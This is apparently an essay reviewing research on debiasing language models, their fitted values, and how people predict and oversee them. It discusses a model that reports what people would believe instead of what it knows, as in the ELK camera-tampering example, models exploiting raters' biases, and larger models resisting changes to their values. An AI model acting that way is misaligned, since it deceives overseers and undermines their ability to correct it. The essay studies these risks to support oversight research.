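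Other recent work tries to limit the damage from supervisors' mistakes. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students trained by weak supervisors still do worse than those trained on correct answers, and that confident mistakes can ruin a student's training when the questions are of a new kind. Its method uses the weak model's internal activity to estimate which of that model's labels to trust. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proposes choosing supervisors by what the student inherits from them. By that standard, a rater who makes scattered mistakes could be a better supervisor than a more accurate rater who always neglects base rates.

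### Reporting what is true or what people would believe

A model may contain the correct information and still answer as a mistaken person would. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what security cameras and other sensors will show. An AI uses these predictions to choose plans that lead to good-looking footage, but some of those plans would work by tampering with the cameras. The model may contain the information that the cameras were tampered with, and the problem is how to extract it.

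Suppose developers train a second system, a reporter, to answer questions such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. People supply the answers in simple cases they fully understand. At least two kinds of reporter would answer every training question correctly. One puts the predictor's information into plain language. The other works out what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera, the first reporter would say the diamond is gone, while the second would say it is still there.

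Biased answers in the training data favor the reporter that gives the answer people believe over the one that gives the model's own answer. If people answer 80 percent to the cab problem and the developers treat that as correct, only the first reporter gets full marks. If the developers treat 41 percent as correct, training favors the second reporter, much as putting a few coins in odd places trained the CoinRun agent to pursue coins.

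Losing a human bias can be a good sign, because a model that answers 41 percent isn't just reproducing what most people would believe. It isn't a very strong sign, since the model may be reproducing what a statistician would believe, and the photograph would also fool a statistician.

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, by Christiano and his co-authors, treated this as an open problem, and the Alignment Research Center, which published it, offered prizes for solutions. The Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, or depend more on the predictor's internal state. The Center objects that a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video. Its answers would then vary a great deal without being more honest.

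### Whether norms disappear along with errors

Training text isn't labeled to show which human habits are mistakes. It includes both the error of answering 80 percent and the norm of refusing insulting offers. A training process strong enough to remove the error could also remove the norm, without anyone deciding that it should.

Something like this may already have happened with risk. Ge and colleagues compared models with and without mathematical training and found that the mathematical versions chose gambles almost as a payoff maximizer would. There's no sign that the developers were trying to change the models' attitude to risk. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in economic games. GPT-4o cooperated too much by human standards, while the reasoning model o3-mini came closer to maximizing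 its payoff.

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that models tend to reproduce the most common patterns of word use in their training data. Common patterns aren't necessarily true or good, so a model may lose a bias merely because text without that bias is more common.

One reply is that the text does, in a way, mark errors. Most people who answer 80 percent will change their minds if someone counts out the cabs. A person who turned down a dollar won't be embarrassed to hear that a dollar is more than nothing, because she already knew that. A model that predicts how such conversations continue has to learn the difference between these reactions. I find this fairly convincing for the clear cases.

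It helps less with the disputed ones. Economists have often treated such refusals as irrational, and philosophers disagree about whether partiality to one's own family is a mistake. A model could also learn the difference from text and then undergo further training with a reward that doesn't depend on it.

Another reply is that developers can put norms back. Lu and colleagues propose fine-tuning models towards either rational or moral preferences, so a developer who dislikes a payoff maximizer doesn't have to accept one. But someone first has to notice that a norm is missing. The chatbots that Cheung and colleagues tested had already been trained to behave well, and that training seems to have caused their tendency to say no.

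A developer could also try to prevent the loss by mixing in exercises where the larger sum is the wrong choice, as Langosco and colleagues did with randomly placed coins in CoinRun. Randomizing the coin's position in two percent of levels helped a great deal. But in another experiment, they trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When they placed the cheese randomly within a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. Similarly, a few exercises about insulting offers might teach a model to refuse one dollar out of ten without teaching it when to turn down money more generally.

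## Studies that measure consistency and values together

Researchers have to measure both norms and errors to find out whether training has removed a norm along with an error. Most bias tests measure only how accurate or consistent a model's answers are, and most economic games measure only how it treats other players. A few recent studies have given models enough choices to estimate both the models' preferences and how consistent those preferences are.

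### Fitting a utility function to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world each would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options.

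They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. They assumed that each outcome has an average utility, μ, and that its utility on a given occasion varies around that average with a spread of σ. The chance of choosing x over y is then

Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ turns a number into a probability: 0 becomes 50 percent, 1 becomes 84 percent and 2 becomes 98 percent. Suppose curing a disease has an average utility of 2 for a model and a kayak has 1. If the bottom of the fraction, the combined spread, is 1, the model chooses the cure 84 percent of the time. If the spread falls to 0.5, it chooses the cure 98 percent of the time, although it values both outcomes as it did before.

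The fitted utilities predicted choices better for models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge. Circular preferences among three outcomes also became rarer, falling below 1 percent of cases in the largest models, compared with the 25 percent that coin tosses would produce. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

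One human inconsistency became clearer in larger models, however. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and another sum up to five years later, and found that larger models' choices fitted hyperbolic discounting more closely. For example, suppose someone values a sum n months away at 1/(1 + 0.2n) of its face value. She takes $1,000 today over $1,100 next month, because the $1,100 is worth only $917 to her. But she prefers $1,100 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve, since these are worth $306 and $294 to her. When the twelve months have passed, she will switch to the $1,000, because she will again be choosing between $1,000 today and $1,100 next month. So a model can lose its circular preferences and still share another inconsistency with people.

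### Preferences about lives

Mazeika and colleagues also estimated how models trade one good against another. By their calculation, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and one atheist's life about as much as ten Christian lives. It valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, though they also tended to be more opposed to gaining power by force.

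The ten-to-one figures are less solid than they sound. To get them, the researchers fitted a curve for each group of people:

utility of saving N lives = a × ln N + b

If two groups have the same a, and the utilities of saving equal numbers from each differ by g, the exchange rate is e^(g/a). When g is 0.5, the rate is 1.6 to 1 if a is 1, but 12 to 1 if a is 0.2. A model with a small a, whose utilities depend little on the number of lives, can therefore seem to value one nationality far more than another. That would be a serious fault in a model that allocates medical aid, but it might resemble the human difficulty in caring about large numbers more than it resembles contempt for Americans.

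More capable models also had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training text. Some of this convergence may just be reduced noise. Suppose two models have the same values, but half of the variation in each one's fitted utilities comes from its own misreadings of the outcomes. Their utilities will correlate at about 0.5. If better reading cuts that share to a tenth of the variation, the correlation rises to 0.9 without any change in values. Models that converge with each other also aren't necessarily converging with people, and the researchers compared them with simulated politicians and citizens, not real ones.

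### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave similar answers when the researchers changed the language, punctuation, phrasing or option labels, or put the question after a long software task. Each model's utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. Critics have found larger effects by changing other things.

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from 11 countries on a scale with a neutral midpoint, and it chose "no preference" every time. When they removed the midpoint, a hierarchy of countries returned. They conclude that such preferences largely result from how researchers ask about them.

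That conclusion seems too strong for this case. An entirely indifferent model shouldn't produce a hierarchy even when it has to choose, because swapping the order of the options cancels out a habit of always answering "A". GPT-4o may have a weak tendency that it doesn't express when it can decline to choose, or it may have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable reply.

Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of the answer's text, often shifted a model's responses by more than the standard deviation between countries. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Zhang (2026) reports that adding emotional but irrelevant material to moral questions could shift models' judgments by over 30 percent, even when the right answer was clear.

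In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the utility experiment with five models and 50 outcomes. They put each choice inside a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The overall ranking barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, so models still preferred saving lives to receiving money. But about 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when writing a school essay, but it did so for none of them when writing a news article.

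Trhlik and colleagues also divided one outcome's utility by another's to get an exchange rate. For the typical pair, the highest rate across five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Random noise alone would produce some gap, and the ratio becomes erratic when the second utility is near zero. In a separate experiment on opinions about countries, using Llama-3.3-70B, they did compare context with smaller changes. Changing the context had a significant effect in 37 percent of comparisons, paraphrasing in 10 percent, and changing the temperature in 5 percent.

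These shifts might come from the role a model plays. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what it expects a Reddit user to choose. Trhlik and colleagues don't settle whether context changes a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user wants. Claude was the most sensitive to context and the small Llama-3.1-8B the least, so stability didn't increase with capability among these five models.

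*Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests consistency another way, by varying an outcome by degrees. It uses 100 ladders of graded statements, which might run, for example, from a mild headache to a severe migraine. A model with coherent preferences should pick each successive statement more often than the last, or each less often, over the same 30 comparison statements. The results suggest that models are less coherent than Mazeika and colleagues thought, and that reasoning before answering matters more for coherence than model size does.

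### Offering models what they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, replicated the basic result with seven newer models. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94 percent of the choices left out of the fit. The researchers then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. For example, a model might write an essay about bike lanes for a competition after learning that the sponsor would save 60 giant pandas if its essay won.

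Judges compared essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations without seeing which outcome the models were working for. Work done for an outcome the model preferred beat work done for one it ranked low 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers simply told the models to try harder, the work done under that instruction won 76.8 percent of the time.

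One objection is that the models could tell the competition was fake. The companion essay *Do LLMs Have Desires?* replies that the models did worse work when the prize was harmful, such as funding for bioweapons, so they weren't ignoring the prize. It concludes that the odd preferences are probably not a safety concern.

The evidence is less reassuring than that. A conscientious surgeon operates equally carefully on patients she likes and dislikes, yet she might still favour some of them if she had to choose who got the only donated kidney. Similarly, developers train models to do good work for anyone who asks, so a model's preference could stay hidden in an essay competition but still matter when the model's job is to choose.

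### Consistent and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They gave the same model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Here "bias" means the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, whatever its cause. Variance measures how much the model's answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

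The cab problem, whose answer is about 41 percent, shows how this works. Suppose three models each alternate between two answers (the first happens to give the same one twice):

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share from variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 and 80 | 1,521 | 0 | 1,521 | 0% |
| 60 and 80 | 841 | 100 | 941 | 11% |
| 35 and 49 | 1 | 49 | 50 | 98% |

The last model is the most "incoherent" by this measure, although its answers are the most accurate and vary less than the second model's. It has almost no consistent error, so nearly all of its error is random.

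Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The random share of the models' errors grew as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about equally accurate. However, giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most of them, so longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the incoherence.

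Larger Qwen3 models had a smaller random share of error on easy questions. On the hardest questions, it tended to rise with size, but the trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced the random part, as expected from statistics, but a model acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

The researchers conclude that failures on long, complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. But nearly all their tasks had a clear correct answer, and they believe the training objectives for such tasks were sound. They acknowledge that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could make up most failures as models improve. In that case, a model trained to take the larger sum would do so more and more reliably.

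These results are compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models choose more consistently. A one-letter answer leaves little room for errors to build up, and fitting a utility function averages out much of the randomness that remains.

### What greater consistency changes

Consistency affects how often an AI achieves its goals, even if it doesn't change the AI's values. Suppose an AI's plan requires ten decisions in a row, and one wrong decision ruins it. If each decision serves the goal 90 percent of the time, the plan succeeds about 35 percent of the time. At 99 percent, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time. This improvement is good if the AI is trying to cure a disease, but bad if it is trying to avoid shutdown.

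The link from consistency to different values is much weaker. Mazeika and colleagues' models differed in size, training text and fine-tuning, so a trend across them can't show that consistency caused a change in values. Affonso's models had fairly similar strategic skills but cooperated at very different rates.

Noise could also make values seem to change. Mazeika and colleagues measured a model's opposition to value change as the correlation between how severely a future change would reverse its preferences and how little it liked that change. Random answers push any correlation towards zero, so a larger model with the same attitude but steadier answers would look more opposed. The same effect would exaggerate the more reassuring trend of larger models being more opposed to coercive power.

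### A before-and-after test

To show that losing a bias changes values, a study would have to compare the same model before and after debiasing and measure its values separately. Researchers could fine-tune one copy on correct answers to base-rate problems and another on an equal number of problems it could already solve. If both copies then became less willing to refuse insulting offers, the cause would be fine-tuning in general, not the loss of the bias. If the bias is responsible, a third copy trained to neglect base rates more should change in the opposite direction from the first.

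The exercises shouldn't mention payoffs, because a model could learn directly from them to prefer larger sums. The researchers would also need several training runs, since some biases vary with the random seed, and would have to check which biases the training had removed. In Huang and colleagues' tests, for example, instructions meant to reduce bias raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on framing questions but lowered it by 21 points on hyperbolic discounting.

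The measure of values has to distinguish a changed preference from one that is only more consistent. Suppose a model refuses the one-dollar offer 69 percent of the time because refusing has a utility 1 point higher than accepting, and the noise in the two utilities has a combined spread of 2. If debiasing reduces the spread to 0.5 and leaves the 1-point gap unchanged, refusals rise to 98 percent. In this formula, less noise can move a rate further from 50 percent but never across it. A fall from 69 to 30 percent would therefore mean that accepting now had the higher utility. That change could still come from a different belief about the offer rather than different values, so the question should state the relevant facts.

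*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that could help, which uses a set of choices to estimate preferences and decision errors separately. The estimates are then used to predict what models do in the last round of economic games, where planning ahead no longer matters. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the models' own payoffs, so a before-and-after study should include behaviour in games as well as stated choices.

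A brief search found no study with this full design, though some come close. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) trained models with methods that psychologists use to reduce prejudice, then scored them on stereotypes and reasoning. Those tests could show whether debiasing harmed the models' reasoning, but not whether it changed their values more generally.

Agarwal and Choudhury (2026), in *Geometry of Values*, fine-tuned two small Llama models on dilemmas between honesty, justice and autonomy. The training removed a strong habit of choosing the first option. They also took the change in a model's internal numbers and removed the part associated with following instructions in general, which isolated the part that made the model favour one value over another. They could then use this part to produce a model with the opposite stance. This suggests that a model's skill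 at answering such questions is at least partly separable from the value it favours.

Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's values and measured how consistently it acted on them. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. The share of open questions on which it named the option with the highest fitted utility fell only from 36.6 to 30.0 percent. Its preferences changed more than its tendency to act on them, but this was a small model that followed its fitted utilities only about a third of the time before the fine-tuning.

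## Whether less biased models are easier to predict and oversee

Estimating a model's utilities takes many questions, and most people who rely on a model will never ask them. They guess what it will do from a few conversations and what they would do themselves. A model without human biases might be easier for them to predict because it has fewer quirks to learn, or harder because it is less like them.

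### Predicting an agent by assuming it is rational

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. A physicist could predict a chess computer's moves by calculating what its circuits will do, and a programmer could do it by working through the code. An opponent does better to ask what a good player who wanted to win would do in the computer's position. Dennett called this third approach the intentional stance: working out what an agent ought to believe and want given its situation, then expecting it to do whatever best serves those wants.

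The approach assumes that the agent is rational, so it should work better each time the agent loses a bias. Someone who knows that a model maximises its average payoff can predict, without having seen it gamble, that it will choose an 80 percent chance of $5,000 over a sure $3,500. Ge and colleagues fitted a simple formula to models' choices, and it described reasoning models far better than conversational ones. A consistent model also needs less testing. An overseer who wants to cover three wordings of a question and two orders of its options has to test six cases if a model's choices depend on both wording and order, but only one if they depend on neither.

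But random variation, rather than bias itself, makes an agent hard to predict. A model that always answers 80 percent to the cab problem is as easy to predict as one that always answers 41 percent, once someone knows which answer it gives.

The intentional stance also requires knowing what the agent wants. We can usually guess this for people and animals. For a model, the natural first guess is what its developer intended, but the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin shows that this guess can be wrong. In the chess variant antichess, players win by losing all their pieces. Someone who watches a strong antichess program and thinks it is playing ordinary chess will mispredict many of its moves, and learning that the program is very good will only make her more confident in her predictions.

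Even when an AI's goal is clear, greater skill makes the outcome easier to predict but the individual actions harder. A beginner can be sure that the chess engine Stockfish will beat her, but she can't predict each of its moves, because if she could, she would play as well as it does. This hardly matters in chess, where every legal move is acceptable, but it matters a lot if a company asks a model to raise profits and some ways of doing so are illegal.

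An overseer who can't predict a conclusion may still be able to check it. Few people can see that 8633 is 89 times 97, but most people can check it by multiplying. A twenty-year investment plan has no such quick check. If the model reasons about the plan better than the overseer does, she may be unable to tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

### Using oneself as the model

People often predict what others will do by imagining what they themselves would do in the same position. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, found that people do much the same with AI. They paid people to make choices involving risk, delay, sharing and strategy, then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf in the same problems. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Individuals' predictions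 also followed their own choices, so people who chose differently expected different choices from the same model.

He and colleagues describe both tendencies with one formula:

predicted AI choice = average human choice + ρ × (own choice − average human choice) + r × (AI's choice − average human choice)

An accurate predictor has a ρ of 0 and an r of 1. Suppose people put an average of $50 out of $100 into a risky investment, while a cautious woman puts in $20 and the AI puts in $90. If her ρ is 0.5 and her r is 0.25, she predicts that the AI will invest 50 − 15 + 10 = $45, half the true figure. If the next version has no caution left and invests all $100, her prediction rises by only $2.50.

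People projected their own choices onto other people about as strongly as onto GPT-4o, but they predicted other people much more accurately. More experience with AI didn't improve their predictions of it. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* cites other research in which people attributed mental states to AI based partly on their own expectations, and these attributions predicted how much they trusted it.

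These mistakes can turn an improvement in the AI into a loss for the user. In He and colleagues' theoretical model, the cost of a choice grows with the square of its distance from what the user wanted. Take a man with average preferences, so that only r matters, and let his r be 0.5. Measure distances in tens of dollars, and suppose that deciding for himself costs him 2 in effort and mistakes:

| | AI's actual error | Error he expects | Cost he expects | What he does | Cost he bears |
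| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older version | $30 | $15 | 2.25 | Decides himself | 2 |
| Newer version | $25 | $12.50 | 1.56 | Delegates | 6.25 |

The newer version really is closer to what he wants. It is just close enough for him to trust it when he shouldn't.

GPT-4o is a conversational model from 2024, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would predict a reasoning model. He and colleagues accept that newer models may make choices closer to what people expect. They think the problem of people projecting their own preferences onto a model will last longer, because if people with different tastes each expect the same model to share theirs, most of them must be wrong.

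### What people infer from a few answers

People also have to predict where a model will be competent. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, then showed them how it had answered another question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments across 79 kinds of task.

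For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, they relied on what would be informative about a person. For example, a model that fails an easy question seems unlikely to answer a hard one correctly. But Llama-2 70B could work out a household's propensity to spend and then get a basic arithmetic question wrong. It could also keep track of one footballer through a series of swapped positions and lose track of another in a nearly identical problem.

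A stronger model can do worse on the work people give it. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. The second seems good at mathematics in general, so the user gives it all three subjects. If the questions are evenly divided among them, it gets a third wrong.

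To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight models. They varied how confident a user would need to be before relying on an answer, using higher thresholds to represent situations where errors matter more. GPT-4 scored highest at a threshold of 50 percent (0.569) but lowest at 99 percent (0.379), below the much weaker Alpaca (0.392).

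That reversal is smaller than it sounds, because all eight scores at the 99 percent threshold lay between those two figures. The expectations were also estimates from BERT, a small language model that the researchers had trained on the survey, which asked about unnamed models. These results date from the GPT-4 era, but it isn't clear that the problem they describe has gone away. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses what other researchers call "potemkin understanding", in which a model passes one test of a concept but fails another that any person who understood the concept would find easy. For example, a model might define metaphor correctly and then fail to recognise one.

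People seem slow to learn from experience that an AI can be good at one task and bad at another. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't. If people generally expect this, they may trust a model on unrelated questions because it solves the cab problem.

Asking the model where it will fail is only a partial remedy. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would complete. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at this, except among Claude models. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along, and reasoning models did no better than the others.

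### Improvements that upset a user's habits

Someone who works with one system for long enough can learn its weaknesses, but an update may make that knowledge useless. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, using a game in which players decided whether objects were defective. An AI recommended an answer, and players could either accept it or work out the right answer themselves and earn nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents.

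Marvin was right 80 percent of the time, so a player who always accepted its advice would break even. To make money, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85 percent. If the new version erred only on objects the old one had also got wrong, players did better. If it made new errors, they did worse than players who had received no update.

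The game's payoffs show why. Suppose Marvin is wrong about only the 20 blue squares among 100 objects. A player who has learned this accepts the other 80 recommendations and earns $3.20. An update then makes Marvin right about every blue square but wrong about 15 of the other objects. If the player still accepts recommendations for the same 80 objects, 65 are correct and 15 are wrong, so she earns 20 cents. If the 15 errors had all been among the blue squares, she would still have earned $3.20.

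Bansal and colleagues define a new version's compatibility score as the share of the old version's correct answers that it also gets right. They trained simple prediction programs on 200 examples and again on 5,000, and the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. A program that predicted deaths in hospital had the lowest score, although its overall performance had improved. Penalizing new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended the penalty to suit individual users.

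Correcting a bias can cause trouble even when it adds no new errors. Suppose an investigator has learned that her assistant ignores base rates, so she halves any probability it gives her. When it answers 80 percent to the cab problem, she arrives at 40, which is nearly right. If an updated version without the bias answers 41 percent, she will arrive at about 20 unless someone has told her that the bias is gone. Bansal and colleagues assume that users either accept an answer or do the work themselves, so by their measure this update is perfectly compatible.

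Changes in how a model treats other people are harder to describe in a release note. Cooperation rates have shifted greatly between versions from the same company, so a business that chose a model for its cooperative style might not notice a change until an upgrade had annoyed its suppliers.

### What people expect when an AI bargains

In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), researchers at University College Dublin found that people expect an AI to rely more on reason than a typical person does. On a scale from 1 (mainly feeling) to 9 (mainly reason), the average rating was 8.35 for an AI and 4.33 for a person.

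They then had 626 people play a single round of the ultimatum game for one dollar. Every participant received an offer of 10 cents, supposedly from another participant or from a recently developed AI. Participants accepted 49.2 percent of the offers they thought came from the AI and 37.5 percent of those they thought came from a human. The researchers suggest that people rely more on reason when they think the other player does too.

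That interpretation has some support, since people who saw the proposer as more driven by reason were more likely to accept. But the researchers asked how participants saw the proposer after they had chosen, so participants may have been justifying their choice. They may also have accepted because an AI can't insult them, or because they don't expect it to follow norms of fairness. About half the participants still refused the AI's offer.

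In the prisoner's dilemma, the same belief could do harm. The player described earlier cooperates only if she thinks there is at least an 86 percent chance that the other player will. She might cooperate with a person but defect against an AI that she expects to maximise its own payoff, whatever the AI's real aims are.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, cite two studies from 2025 in which people were less willing to accept unfair offers from an AI than from a human. None of these studies is conclusive, and perhaps their results conflict because people react differently to an AI that plays for itself than to one that plays for a person, who would profit from its low offers.

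Niszczota and Antoniou studied norms instead of choices. They paid 1,153 people in Britain to guess how appropriate most others would rate different splits of £10, chosen either by a person or by a language model acting for one. An equal split was rated most appropriate in both cases. But participants rated eight of the eleven possible splits, including the equal one, as less appropriate when the model chose them, so some of the disapproval may be of delegating the decision.

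A second experiment asked 1,505 Americans about refusing offers in the ultimatum game. They considered it at least as appropriate for a model to refuse on someone's behalf as for the person to refuse. They also considered it more appropriate to refuse a model's offer than a person's, but this difference was clear only for offers of more than half, not for the unfairly low offers that people usually refuse. So a model that turns down an insulting bid for its client's car wouldn't break any norm these people recognise, and a newer version that accepted every bid might surprise the client more.

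People's general opinions about AI also don't seem to guide their specific predictions very well. The Dublin participants rated AI as far more driven by reason than people are, but participants in the study by He and colleagues expected GPT-4o to choose much as people do.

### Predictable choices and readable reasons

An overseer might learn to predict a model's choices and still misunderstand why it makes them. Araujo and Uhlig, in *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, had language models play the ultimatum game for different stakes against people and other AIs. The models' behaviour varied but was predictable given the stakes and the type of opponent. Some made offers so large that they looked altruistic, but in the models' reasoning these offers reflected the risk that the other player would refuse, which Araujo and Uhlig call puzzling to a human observer.

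An overseer who had seen only the model's offers could predict the next one quite well and would probably call the model generous. She would then expect it to keep giving money away in a dictator game, where the other player can't refuse. An overseer who had read its reasoning would expect it to give less. The reasons matter most in situations unlike those the overseer has already seen, including many of the ones she worries about.

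A model's reasoning can also be easy to read but a poor guide to its choice. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites several studies in which models' written explanations left out features of the question that systematically affected their answers. A model might clearly explain why it prefers the first of two job candidates, even though it would have preferred the second if she had been listed first. An overseer would learn more about that model by swapping the candidates' order than by reading its explanation.

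Losing a bias can make a model easier to predict without making it easier to oversee. A model that stops responding to the order in which candidates are presented is easier to predict. Its explanation may also become more accurate, since it can no longer leave out the effect of that order. But if the model now weighs two hundred facts about each candidate where a person would weigh five, nobody will be able to follow how it reached its decision.

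### Biases the overseer has too

Besides predicting the model, the overseer has to judge its answers, and her own biases then matter as much as the model's.

Suppose a reviewer checks a model's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions by answering them herself and looking for disagreements. She and the model both neglect base rates, so they get the same 20 questions wrong. They agree on everything, so she finds none of the errors. A new model without the bias gets only 5 questions wrong, and its errors are independent of hers. On average, they will both be wrong about 1 question, only the model about 4, and only the reviewer about 19. She now sees 23 disagreements and can find 4 of the model's 5 errors. But the model is right in the other 19 disagreements, and if she trains it to agree with her, she will put the bias back.

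A model can also learn that its raters have a bias without sharing it. Christiano and colleagues' second kind of reporter, which works out what a person would believe, would answer 80 percent to the cab problem if its raters believed that. Other biases make manipulation easier. A manager may approve a $40,000 budget more readily if the proposal first mentions a $100,000 alternative, and a model could learn to include such an alternative even if irrelevant numbers don't affect its own estimates.

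Models often overestimate how rational people are, but this probably does little to stop them from learning to exploit human biases, because training on approval can reinforce whatever worked even if the model has no general theory of human error. Developers could test for this by asking the model the same question twice, telling it once that ordinary raters will judge its answer and once that the answer will be checked against a known one. If it answers 80 for the raters and 41, the correct answer, for the check, then lack of skill doesn't explain its first answer.

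Raters may also behave unusually because they know they are training an AI. In *Do people think fast or slow when training AI*, people played the ultimatum game, and some of them knew that their choices would train an AI to respond to proposals in a later session. Those who knew rejected unfair offers, even though accepting would have earned them more. The paper also cites earlier evidence that people change their behaviour when they know they are training an AI. A model that learns from such people may learn a stricter standard of fairness than they usually apply. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether developers want a model to learn what people do or what they think they should do.

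### Using one AI to check another

If human reviewers are biased and slow, developers can have one model check another. This works best when the two models make different mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how often models' mistakes differ.

Simple agreement is a misleading measure, because two accurate models will agree on most questions anyway. If each is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are right 81 percent of the time and both are wrong 1 percent of the time, so they match on 82 percent of questions. An earlier measure asks how much of the remaining gap they close:

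similarity = (observed matches − expected matches) / (1 − expected matches)

If the two models match on 91 percent of questions, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to account for the models' probabilities and whether they choose the same wrong answer.

They applied it to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or base design.

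Some of this similarity may be harmless. If the answer key is wrong, models that give the right answer will appear to share a mistake. Better models may also settle on the wrong answers that are closest to the truth. Goel and colleagues found only a slight rise in similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty isn't the main explanation, but this doesn't rule out faulty answer keys.

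They also had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers were correct. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is justified, because capable judges tend to resemble other capable models, whose answers are more often correct. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen had scored 41 percent and the Llama 51 percent.

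A checker that differs from the model also has advantages in training. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on weaker models' answers, the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes. They could also learn things that training on correct answers hadn't taught, getting 42 percent of the questions right that the weaker model had answered correctly and a strong model trained on correct answers had missed. Goel and colleagues point out that all these results are correlations, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

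Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

where n is the number of judges and c is the average correlation. For ten judges this gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. With the same correlation, a thousand judges would still be worth fewer than five. In up to 28 percent of their comparisons between two systems, one seemed significantly better only because the analysis had ignored the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a panel that was worse than its own best member, because the weaker judges repeated one another's mistakes and outvoted it.

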